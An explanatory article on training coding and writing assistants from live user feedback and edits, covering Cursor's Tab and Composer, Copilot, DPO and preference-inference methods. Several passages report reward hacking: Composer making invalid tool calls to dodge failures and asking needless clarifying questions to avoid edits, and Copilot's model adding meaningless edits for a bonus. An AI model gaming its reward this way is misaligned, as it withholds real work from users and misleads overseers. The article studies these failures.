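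If a model shows a particular suggestion with probability *q* and otherwise shows nothing, its average reward is *q*(*p* − 0.25), where *p* is the probability that users would accept the suggestion. Raising *q* increases the reward if users would accept the suggestion 40% of the time, and lowering *q* increases it if they would accept it 10% of the time. The model doesn't need a separate part that estimates *p*, although Jackson and colleagues presume that it learns something equivalent.

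The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning feedback on choices made by the version of the model being trained. Suppose the current version offers one wording of a line 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and an update reverses these proportions. The old log still contains nine examples of the first wording for every one of the second, so its average no longer describes the new model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before taking the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes an hour and a half to two hours.

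RLinf built an open version of Cursor's method. With live feedback, each request produces only one suggestion and one user response, so RLinf could not use a common training method that compares several answers to the same request. Instead, it used a method that limits how much each update can change the model, which helps keep training stable when the feedback is noisy. RLinf also had too few real users, so a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, which suggests that the training system works but doesn't show that programmers would accept more of the model's suggestions.

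### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative, the number of acceptances barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Cursor doesn't give the original acceptance rate, but assuming that it was 30%, the change would look like this:

| Tab model | Shown | Accepted | Not accepted |
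|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| New | 79 | 30 | 49 |

Users would get the same number of useful suggestions with about 30% fewer unwanted ones, which is an improvement if unwanted suggestions break people's concentration. These figures don't measure the length of accepted suggestions, which may also have changed. If the 28% increase was in percentage points instead, the rate would have risen from 30% to 58%, and the number of acceptances would have risen by about half.

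The May and November 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions also showed suggestions less often and had a higher acceptance rate. But a higher acceptance rate doesn't always come from showing less. With the April release, according to GitHub, the rate of showing suggestions rose by 17.9% and the acceptance rate by 10%. If both changes are relative, users accepted about 30% more suggestions (1.179 × 1.10 ≈ 1.30). GitHub says that release strongly improved the model's quality.

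### Suggestions that nobody sees

When the model shows nothing, the reward is 0, so the policy gradient update leaves the parameters unchanged. The model therefore learns only from suggestions that users see. If training makes a kind of suggestion very rare, the model gets little further evidence about whether it should be rare.

Suppose users accept 15% of Tab's suggestions in SQL, a database query language, and the model learns to stop making them. Later training on other languages also improves its SQL, and users would now accept 40%. The model could get more reward by suggesting SQL again, but the log contains no SQL suggestions, so this can't be learned from it. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because it counts only suggestions that users saw.

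One solution is to show a few suggestions that the model would normally withhold. Cursor handles 400 million requests a day, so doing this on one request in 1,000 would provide up to 400,000 extra user responses a day. It would disrupt users far less than switching off the classifiers altogether, as JetBrains does.

A company could also compare a withheld suggestion with what the user typed next. A match would be good evidence that the suggestion was correct, but a mismatch would be only weak evidence that it was wrong, since the user might have been happy with the suggested code too. Smart Compose's ExactMatch test has the same weakness.

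The label can be missing even when the user saw suggestions. For *All You Need Is Logs* (2022), JetBrains trained a model to rank the entries in its older completion menus, using only sessions in which the user picked something. The training data marked that entry as correct in every menu shown during the session, and the other entries as wrong. This can teach a model to put the right entry near the top, but not to recognise when the whole menu is useless, because the data exclude sessions in which the user picked nothing.

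### Using a language model as the grader

Instead of training directly on acceptances, developers can use a language model to grade suggestions, including ones that no user has seen. Microsoft did this for Copilot's latest inline model, which handles both completions at the cursor and edits elsewhere. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the model produced eight responses for each recorded situation during the first phase of reinforcement learning, and a grader gave each a reward of 1 or 0.

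If a training example needed no edit, the model earned 1 for staying silent and 0 for making any suggestion. If an edit was needed and the model made none, a second language model judged whether silence was still acceptable. Suggested edits had to pass automatic checks and then score at least 0.8 out of 1 from the judging model. Silence could therefore be right or wrong, whereas in Cursor's example it always earned 0.

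Microsoft drew on user behaviour indirectly, by testing the grader on situations in which users had accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. Over 24 rounds, an AI agent then examined the grader's mistakes and revised the grader's instructions. As a result, the grader failed 8.4% fewer good suggestions and passed 1.1% fewer bad ones.

The researchers caution that these records of user behaviour are noisy, and one of their experiments shows that rejections can be misleading. Copilot sometimes repeated an ignored suggestion in a different form. Preventing this cut explicit dismissals per user by 22.4%, while acceptances didn't change significantly. Both groups of users had the same model, so the difference came entirely from the editor. Training the model directly on dismissals would have penalised it for repetitions that the editor caused.

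A grader can also reward the wrong behavior. When Microsoft added a bonus for responses that contained several edits, the model learned to add meaningless ones, such as trivial comments. Versions trained with the bonus produced slightly more edits per response (a median of 1.41, against 1.33). But the language model judging them in later tests approved fewer (30.7%, against 34.4%), and Microsoft dropped the bonus.

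In the live test of the finished model and its editor changes, suggestions appeared 11% faster. Acceptances per user rose by 4.4% and dismissals fell by 10.1%, but neither change was statistically significant after allowing for the 12 measures tested. The model trained with the grader could replace two older ones without clear harm, but the test doesn't show that its suggestions were better.

Academic researchers often train models without data on user behaviour. According to Masud and colleagues, published methods for code completion mostly reward similarity to existing code or other measures that depend on it, because a completion is often a fragment that can't be run and tested.

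### Training Composer on live use

A coding agent is harder to reward than an autocomplete model because its users make requests, read replies and judge changes across many files. Cursor does most of Composer's reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the agent attempts each problem several times and receives rewards for correct, concise code and additional rewards for style and communication.

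Jackson and colleagues argue in their post on Composer that simulations leave out something important, because a computer is much easier to imitate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to earn more reward.

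Cursor therefore adds training on real sessions. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model and runs a set of tests, including a benchmark built from its own engineers' work. If performance hasn't declined significantly, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to on-policy. Each update needs a lot of data because user responses are a noisy signal.

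Cursor tested the result by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These gains are small but plausible. If 60% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 61.4% persisted afterward. Cursor gives no confidence intervals or starting rates, so readers can't easily judge how certain or important the changes are. Shorter waits may also account for some of the drop in complaints. Persistence can also rise if an agent avoids difficult edits, leaving users fewer edits to undo.

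### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

At one point during this training, Composer learned to avoid difficult edits. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning more reward without doing what the designers intended. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

One problem involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Its model, Composer, then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward.

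Suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure gives −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, so training makes such attempts less likely. Training never makes broken calls less likely, because those examples are missing from the data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. Labels are similarly missing for unseen suggestions, but here the model's own behaviour determined which examples were missing.

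In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

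A reward of 0 for making no suggestion makes sense for Tab, because the user hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. But a user who asks Composer to fix a bug is worse off with a needless question than with a good edit, so the reward for the question has to be lower.

### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to game its reward, but argue that real users make it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempt at cheating in effect becomes a bug report. They add that a higher reward must mean a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want".

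That condition is the weak point in the argument. Cursor calculates Composer's reward from logs, and in both cases the reward failed to capture what users wanted. Users who received a needless question were probably annoyed, but their annoyance could not correct the model unless it affected the reward. Cursor's staff caught the problem by monitoring the model's behaviour. They also monitor it in simulated training, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* says they found the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal.

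Real users provide evidence that a simulation lacks. They know what they meant by a vague request, and they complain about problems that nobody thought to test for. If a button doesn't work, they will probably say so in their next message. They are much less likely to complain about a security flaw they haven't noticed, and people often approve an agent's work without reviewing it closely. Live feedback should therefore catch more of the failures that users can see, but a model could still earn a high reward for code with faults they don't notice.

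Longer tasks will change the feedback again. Most Composer users now respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before anyone checks the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because people will judge finished work. It may still be hard to learn from, because one verdict on hours of work doesn't show which step went wrong. Cursor already faces this problem in simulated training, where a single attempt can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. For Composer 2.5, it added written feedback on specific parts of the attempt.

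## Turning a user's edits into a training signal

Users' edits are specific feedback because they change particular words and supply the replacements. But an edit can be used as an example to copy, as half of a preference pair or as a penalty, and each use makes a different assumption about what the edit shows.

### How far the final text is from the draft

The penalty usually comes from edit distance, here counted in tokens, so each token inserted, deleted or substituted adds 1. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues divide it by the length of the draft, so that ten changes count for more in a short email than in a long report:

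edit cost = edit distance ÷ number of tokens in the draft

Suppose an assistant drafts "The meeting is on Tuesday", and each word is one token.

| User's final text | Change | Edit distance | Edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Tuesday | None | 0 | 0 |
| The meeting is not on Tuesday | Inserts "not" | 1 | 0.2 |
| The meeting is on Thursday | Replaces "Tuesday" | 1 | 0.2 |
| We meet on Tuesday | Replaces "The" and "meeting", deletes "is" | 3 | 0.6 |

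By this measure, a draft that says the opposite of the truth is only a third as bad as an accurate draft in a style the user dislikes. The measure can also exceed 1 if the final text is longer than the draft. Replacing these five words with 12 completely different ones would give 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4.

Edit distance is a better guide to effort. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 AI-written answers. The correlation between edit distance and editing time was 0.68, so distance accounted for a little under half of the variation in time.

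Ordinary edit distance exaggerates the work of moving a paragraph, because it counts every word as deleted and then inserted again. Devatine and Abraham propose a measure based on file compression, which counts how many new chunks are needed to describe the final text given the draft, so a moved paragraph adds very few. This measure's correlation with editing time was 0.71, and rose to 0.81 when the measure also treated the reference answers, which the experts could copy from, as known text. On a set of translators' corrections, it did about as well as edit distance, possibly because the translators' software didn't directly support moving blocks of text.

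The link between edit distance and quality is weaker. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers edited 1,057 AI-written paragraphs and rated each one before and after. Writers edited better drafts less, but the correlation between the initial rating and the edit distance was only −0.31. The amount of editing also depends on the editor. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. If a company compares edit distances across users, the differences may therefore reflect how picky each user is.

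### Three ways to learn from one edit

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the final text. If *x* is the request and its context, and π(final | *x*) is the probability that the model writes the final text in response, training minimises

loss = −log π(final | *x*)

Fine-tuning on the user's final text treats it as a demonstration of what the assistant should have written. But people usually edit a draft only until it is good enough, so the final text stays close to the draft and may be far from what they wanted. If someone who wanted a three-line email receives five paragraphs, corrects a misspelt name and sends it, fine-tuning on that email teaches the model to write five paragraphs.

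A user may also know things that the model doesn't. If a colleague phoned the user to move a meeting to Thursday, the assistant couldn't have learned the new day from the request, so training it on the corrected sentence teaches it to guess.

Another option is to treat the final text and the draft as a preference pair, with the final text marked as better. This makes a more modest claim, which can be true even if both texts are poor. Misra and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from such pairs, whose loss is

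loss = −log σ(β log [π(final | *x*) / π₀(final | *x*)] − β log [π(draft | *x*) / π₀(draft | *x*)])

Here π₀ is the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how close the trained model must stay to the original. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the final text becomes more likely relative to the draft.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write what the user wanted. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.41 if training doubles the probability of the final text and leaves the draft's unchanged. It also falls to 0.41 if training halves the probability of the final text and cuts the draft's to a quarter of its original value.

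Edits are especially prone to this problem because the two texts share most of their words. Words before the first change have the same probability in both texts, so they cancel out. After that change, training raises the probability of many identical words in one text and lowers it in the other. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DPO can lose accuracy when the edit distance between two responses is small, and that a variant called Smaug adds a term to keep the preferred text likely.

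DPO also gets no training signal from a draft that the user leaves unchanged, because the draft and the final text are identical and the two terms in the loss cancel. Fine-tuning, by contrast, would reinforce such a draft.

The remaining method uses the edit cost. A separate model, *f*, learns to predict how much users will edit a given draft, by minimising the average of

(*f*(*x*, draft) − edit cost)²

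Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write drafts that are predicted to need little editing, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This method can learn from unedited drafts, which count as zero change, but it uses only the amount of change and discards the wording of the final text. Adding or removing "not" therefore counts as a small change even though it reverses the meaning. Similarly, a reward for similarity to a merged patch can favour a wrong patch that differs by one character. An assistant could also reduce the amount of editing relative to draft length by padding drafts with harmless sentences that users don't bother to delete.

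The cost model may also be wrong about drafts unlike any in the log, and reinforcement learning tends to lead the assistant to such drafts. Misra and colleagues propose using the highest cost consistent with the logged data, so that the assistant gains nothing from drafts whose cost is uncertain. They concede that this highest cost is generally impractical to compute.

### What the theory assumes about users

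Misra and colleagues ask how close each method can get to an ideal policy, π*, which they define as the one that keeps edit costs low without straying too far from the original model. Text that needs few edits under this policy isn't always the best written or most accurate.

Their main assumption is that users tend to edit towards this ideal. Let *q*(B | *x*, A) be the probability that a user who receives text A turns it into text B. For any two texts, they assume that

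*q*(B | *x*, A) / *q*(A | *x*, B) = π*(B | *x*) / π*(A | *x*)

Misra and colleagues assume that if the ideal policy would write B four times as often as A, users turn A into B four times as often as they turn B into A. Under this assumption, users can make a text worse, but they more often make it better. A second assumption is that, whatever the draft, users have a probability of at least γ of producing the best possible response in one edit.

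From these assumptions they prove that one round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the original model and the ideal policy. If γ is 0.3, up to 70% of the gap may remain in the edited texts. A model fine-tuned on those texts can inherit the remaining gap, and collecting more edited texts doesn't reduce it.

DPO has no such limit under the same assumptions. With enough data, it can get arbitrarily close to the ideal, even if users make only small improvements. But it needs more edits if the logged pairs don't cover the kinds of response the model has to choose between.

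Learning from edit cost can also approach the ideal, provided the original model writes something like the ideal response reasonably often and the edit cost follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The proof doesn't assume that users edit towards the ideal. For all three methods, halving the error from limited data takes about four times as many edits.

These results guarantee that a certain amount of data is sufficient, so they can't show which method will do best on a particular dataset. The assumption about users is also hard to check. As an example that satisfies it, Misra and colleagues describe a user who picks a final text without regard to the draft, in a setting where any two different texts are equally far apart. Real users usually keep most of the draft, and some pairs of texts are much closer together than others.

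### An experiment with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested fine-tuning and DPO on two tasks, writing emails and summarising articles. They left out learning from cost because it was hard to implement. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each type of article had a hidden set of preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". The assistant had to learn these preferences through training, though a system could instead try to describe them in words.

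In this experiment, another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. It had access to the hidden preferences and rewrote the drafts to fit them. A strong user applied every preference on the list, while a weak user applied a random selection each time, like someone who fixes only a few things before sending. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type of user.

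They then tested each trained model for 200 rounds, always with a strong user. The table gives the average edit cost, so lower is better. In the table, "strong" and "weak" refer to the users who supplied the training data.

| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
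| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The fine-tuning results roughly matched the theory. Training on thorough edits nearly halved the amount of editing that summaries needed, but training on partial edits barely helped. With partial edits, DPO did better than fine-tuning on both tasks.

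The theory doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetition before measuring the cost. The repetition can't fully explain the average cost of 1.08, because it makes drafts longer, and a cost above 1 requires a final text longer than the draft.

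Adding the two losses together worked much better for summaries, at 0.21. This may be because DPO pushes the model away from the draft while fine-tuning stops the final text from becoming less likely. But the combination did no better than the untrained model on emails from weak users. Misra and colleagues suspect that the result is sensitive to the weight of each loss, and they had to choose those weights using old edits rather than live ones.

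Since no method won everywhere, they also tried keeping all three trained models and choosing one for each new request. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"): a gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. Their rule picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α√(log *t* / *N*)

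where *t* is the number of the current request, *N* is how often that model has already served one, and α sets how much to explore. Suppose α is 0.2 and there have been 100 requests. Model A has handled 80 of them at an average cost of 0.30, and model B has handled ten at 0.36. The rule gives A a value of about 0.25 and B about 0.22, so B gets the next request. B's record is worse, but it rests on so few requests that B may really be the better model.

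Choosing among models this way avoided the worst failures, but it led to more editing than the combined loss alone on both sets of summaries, because some requests went to weaker models. Misra and colleagues calculated how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. The gaps were nearly equal, at 0.159 for choosing among models and 0.161 for the combined loss. When a different language model played the user at test time, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.096.

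The results show that the methods can recover preferences from edits that consistently follow them, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods would work with people, who get tired, overlook mistakes and add facts the assistant never had. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

### What clinicians' edits teach a model

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), one of the earlier attempts to train on real edits, used 215 AI-written notes on conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes had corrected the notes as part of their normal work. They changed only about 6% of the tokens, far fewer than a user would change by choosing a final text without regard to the draft.

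Yao and colleagues therefore trained on individual tokens. Their method, SALT, lines up the draft with the final text and identifies what the user kept, removed and added. In one of their examples, the draft reads "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the final text "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Training makes the model more likely to write the words that the user kept ("patient" and "aspirin") or added ("doesn't", "want", "to" and "take"), and less likely to write the ones that the user removed ("takes", "one" and "daily"). If the model gives a word the probability *p*, the losses are

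- −log *p* for a word that should become more likely
- −log(1 − *p*) for a word that should become less likely.

A removed word adds 2.3 to the loss if the model still assigns it a 90% probability, but only 0.1 if the probability is 10%. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes that the model is still likely to make.

In a comparison using GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, SALT's summaries overlapped slightly more with the clinicians' final texts (a score of 0.394) than those from fine-tuning (0.381) or DPO (0.379 at best). Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to its penalising the whole draft, even though most of the draft's words also appear in the final text. They acknowledge that SALT doesn't distinguish edits that correct errors from edits that suit the user's personal taste.

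A larger problem with edits of this kind is that they can add information the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined notes from 30,000 patient encounters that a commercial AI tool had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition or change that nothing in the model's input supports. The clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. Even when such an edit is correct, training on it can teach the model to write down test results it has never seen.

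Jeong and colleagues built a dataset they could publish to test the effect. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. The edits were therefore simulated, but the facts they added came from real clinicians.

Fine-tuning on these edits made all three models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records, so measuring only similarity would have made the training look successful. Qwen 2.5 7B's score for overlap in medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score fell from 3.4 to 1.9 out of 5.

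Before training, a language model therefore split each revision into separate changes, checked them against the patient's records and reversed those that had no support. Models trained on the filtered texts kept much of the improvement and largely stayed faithful to the records. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the untrained models' summaries better supported than those from unfiltered training, but in nine, they judged the summaries from filtered training at least as well supported as the untrained models'.

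Ten cases is a very small sample, and the filter makes mistakes. On drafts from one of the models, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported a change. Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected one clinician's personal style, but there the filter agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts often disagreed with one another.

### Rewards from professional writers' edits

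Learning from a preference pair assumes that the final text is better than the draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked this by having twelve of their professional writers rank three versions of paragraphs they hadn't worked on: the AI's draft, another writer's edit of it and an automatic AI edit. The writers ranked the human-edited version first 65% of the time and the original draft last 60% of the time.

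The assumption is therefore usually right when skilled editors are paid to improve a text. Most of their changes also seem to have affected only the wording. In an automatic comparison, about 70% of the edits other than deletions kept the meaning, though the researchers call the comparison's cut-off fuzzy. People who edit an email just to get it sent may improve it less reliably.

The same team (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) then turned the edits into a reward in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* by training a model to pick the better text in each pair and to predict the quality scores that writers gave before and after editing. Because the reward predicts a person's score rather than the number of changes, a one-word edit can in principle change it a lot. The writers were judging style, mostly in fiction, so the reward is unlikely to detect factual errors, such as the wrong day for a meeting.

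On a benchmark of five sets of writing comparisons, the model chose the better text 74% of the time on average, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o3. Its accuracy was 99.8% on a set that pairs human writing with AI writing, but 67% on pairs of human-written passages and 51%, no better than guessing, on crowd workers' choices between chatbots' answers. Some of what it learned from the edits may therefore be how to recognise AI-written prose.

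The reward was still useful for choosing between versions of the same draft. For each of 100 drafts, an AI editor produced 20 revisions, and nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. Writers agreed with the reward 66% of the time overall. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when two texts' scores differed by half a point or less, and about 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A company could therefore train only on pairs with a large gap, but this would discard the subtler edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the selected texts are still far from expert quality.

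### Marking passages instead of rewriting them

Editing takes time and skill, so CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people only to highlight what they liked or disliked in a response and give reasons. The model that had written the response then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end. Each revision produced a new version of the response, which formed a preference pair with the version before it.

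Annotators who marked responses spent 455 seconds on each pair, only 9% longer than people who just chose the better response. The 277 marked responses yielded 1,303 preference pairs. Human judges then compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
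| None | 1383 |
| Fully revised responses, used for fine-tuning | 1377 |
| Choices between two responses | 1465 |
| Original and fully revised response as a pair | 1612 |
| Each step of the revision as a pair | 1634 |

The 169-point difference between the last row and ordinary choices means that judges would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 73% of the time. But the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be close to zero. Using every step was not significantly better than using only the original and the final version.

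Fine-tuning on the revised responses didn't help, but the same texts worked well when each was paired with its draft and marked as preferred. This fits the idea that much of the information comes from the contrast between the two. But the model wrote the revisions itself, so they may have contained little it couldn't already write.

Pairs that differ by one revision caused problems for DPO, as expected, and training sometimes collapsed. CH-Wang and colleagues got their results with a related method designed for pairs of very similar texts. They also point out that nobody knows whether each revision improves the response. After the first few revisions, a text may be half in a new style and half in the old one, which could make it worse than the original even if the finished version is better.

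## Inferring a user's unstated preferences from edits

An assistant can write down what the user seems to want and add this description to the prompt for the next draft, instead of changing the model's parameters. If someone keeps turning paragraphs into lists, the description might be "prefers bullet points". Such a preference is called latent because the user has never stated it and the assistant has to infer it from behaviour.

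In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) favor describing a user's preferences in plain words because fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be very expensive and could undo the safety properties that the original model was tested for. Users can also read and correct the description, which they can't do with a model's parameters.

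### How CIPHER works

Gao and colleagues call their general framework PRELUDE. In each round, the assistant infers a preference from earlier edits and writes a draft, and the user edits it. The cost of the round is the edit distance in tokens, which here isn't divided by the length of the draft. CIPHER, their method for keeping the total cost low, works as follows:

1. The user supplies a context, such as notes for an email. CIPHER converts it into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts have similar numbers.
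2. CIPHER finds the most similar past contexts (one or five in the tests) and retrieves the preference stored with each.
3. If there are several, the language model combines them into one description.
4. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
5. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
6. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the model compares the two texts and writes a new description that explains the edits. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft.
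7. CIPHER stores the result with the context for later rounds.

The search for similar contexts matters because people write differently to a friend than to a manager. The threshold in step 6 keeps CIPHER from overwriting a correct description of the user's preferences. Suppose CIPHER has learned that a user likes bullet points, and the user leaves a bulleted draft unchanged. Without the threshold, the model would find no edits to explain, infer that the user has no preference, and replace the correct description with that inference. CIPHER therefore treats a small edit as a sign that the description was right.

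Treating an unchanged draft as a sign that the inferred preferences were right is a sensible default, but a hurried user may also leave a poor draft unchanged, and CIPHER then stores a wrong description of the user's preferences a second time.

### A test with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues ran CIPHER for 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document, which the assistant wasn't told. There were five types for summaries and four for emails. For example, the user wanted news articles retold as stories for young children and Wikipedia pages summarised as brief bullet points.

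The simulated user first decided whether a draft satisfied the preference and edited it only if it didn't. Without this step, GPT-4 edited every draft, even the satisfactory ones. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
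| One description, updated from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt, no description | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five past contexts, MPNet | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, five past contexts, BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

MPNet and BERT are two models that turn a context into numbers. The better version of CIPHER on each task reduced editing by about 32% for summaries and 73% for emails. An average summary still needed about 165 token changes, compared with 33 when the assistant knew the user's true preference.

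Using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents produced worse summaries than learning no preferences at all, probably because it applied one document type's style to the others. Including past edits in the prompt worked fairly well for summaries but didn't help with emails, and it used far more tokens than CIPHER's short descriptions.

The researchers also checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preference for that type of document than to the preferences for the other types. The most accurate version of CIPHER was right 56.5% of the time for summaries and 48.7% for emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. The version whose emails needed the least editing was right only 36.3% of the time, so a description can reduce editing without matching the true preference very well.

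Some of CIPHER's mistakes persisted. For paper abstracts, the simulated user wanted simple, tweet-like text with emojis. Gao and colleagues published three of the descriptions that CIPHER inferred for these abstracts, from rounds 20, 111 and 193, and all three include bullet points, which weren't part of the preference. The user may have fixed the tone of a bulleted draft but left the bullets, leading CIPHER to infer that the user wanted them.

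### PROSE and the influence of the draft

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) shows how edits can fail to reveal a user's preferences. A simulated user who wanted text for young children received a summary about hot dogs in question-and-answer form. The user simplified the words but kept the questions. A summary the same user wrote from scratch had none.

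Their method, PROSE, therefore learns from texts that users write themselves. It generates its own version of a text using the current description, compares this with the user's version, revises the description and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and scores each part against several of the user's earlier texts, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). It removes parts with a low average score, which should get rid of habits that appeared only once.

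In tests with a simulated user, another model scored how well the assistant's writing followed the user's true preferences. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages for four language models, on a scale where 0% is the score for writing without any preferences and 100% is the score for writing with the true ones.

| Added to the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER's description | 40% |
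| Description from a CIPHER-like method using PROSE's prompts | 61% |
| PROSE's description | 73% |
| The user's earlier texts | 84% |
| PROSE's description and the earlier texts | 88% |

PROSE's reported 33% gain over CIPHER is a gain of 33 percentage points, from 40% to 73%. About 21 of those points come from better-worded prompts, and only 12 from repeated revision and checking. The checks against earlier texts added less than two points. The comparison used a version of CIPHER adapted to learn from writing samples, so it doesn't show how much PROSE would gain from edits.

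Giving the model a user's earlier texts worked better on average than giving it a description of the user's preferences, although PROSE's descriptions did slightly better with GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. A description uses about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the texts, and the user can correct it. But the tests used distinctive preferences, such as ampersands instead of "and" or the style of old radio broadcasts, which are probably easier to recognise than a real person's mild dislike of long introductions.

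### Training the model that writes the description

CIPHER and PROSE rely on an ordinary language model to describe preferences well. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this. The model reads information about a user, such as a few past choices between two answers, and writes a short summary. A second model, whose parameters stay fixed at this stage, uses the summary to answer requests.

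The reward for a summary is the negative of the DPO loss, calculated with the summary in the prompt. The reward is high when the summary makes the answer the user preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. The model therefore learns to write summaries that help predict the user's choices, even if a less predictive one would read better.

In one test, the system had to explain science at the right educational level, and GPT-4o judged the answers against a user profile hidden from the system.

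| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Win rate against no personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| User's past choices | 3,175 | 49% |
| Summary from the untrained model | 536 | 47% |
| Summary from POPI | 53 | 64% |

Shortening the untrained model's summaries to 79 tokens left their win rate at about 48%, so POPI's advantage came from the content of its summaries. POPI's summaries also helped eight other language models, which averaged a 71% win rate. In role-play conversations, where past choices revealed less about the user, these models averaged only 53%.

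POPI hasn't been tested on edits. A draft and its edited version could supply the pairs it needs, but a summary trained on them would reflect any mistaken assumption about why the user made the change.

### Tests with people

Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some written with the true preference. The total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for the others. For PROSE, 16 people compared texts and preferred those written with both PROSE's description and earlier examples over CIPHER's 92% of the time. In both cases, the researchers invented the preferences, so the tests suggest that people can see the difference between the methods' outputs but don't suggest that the methods can work out what people want.

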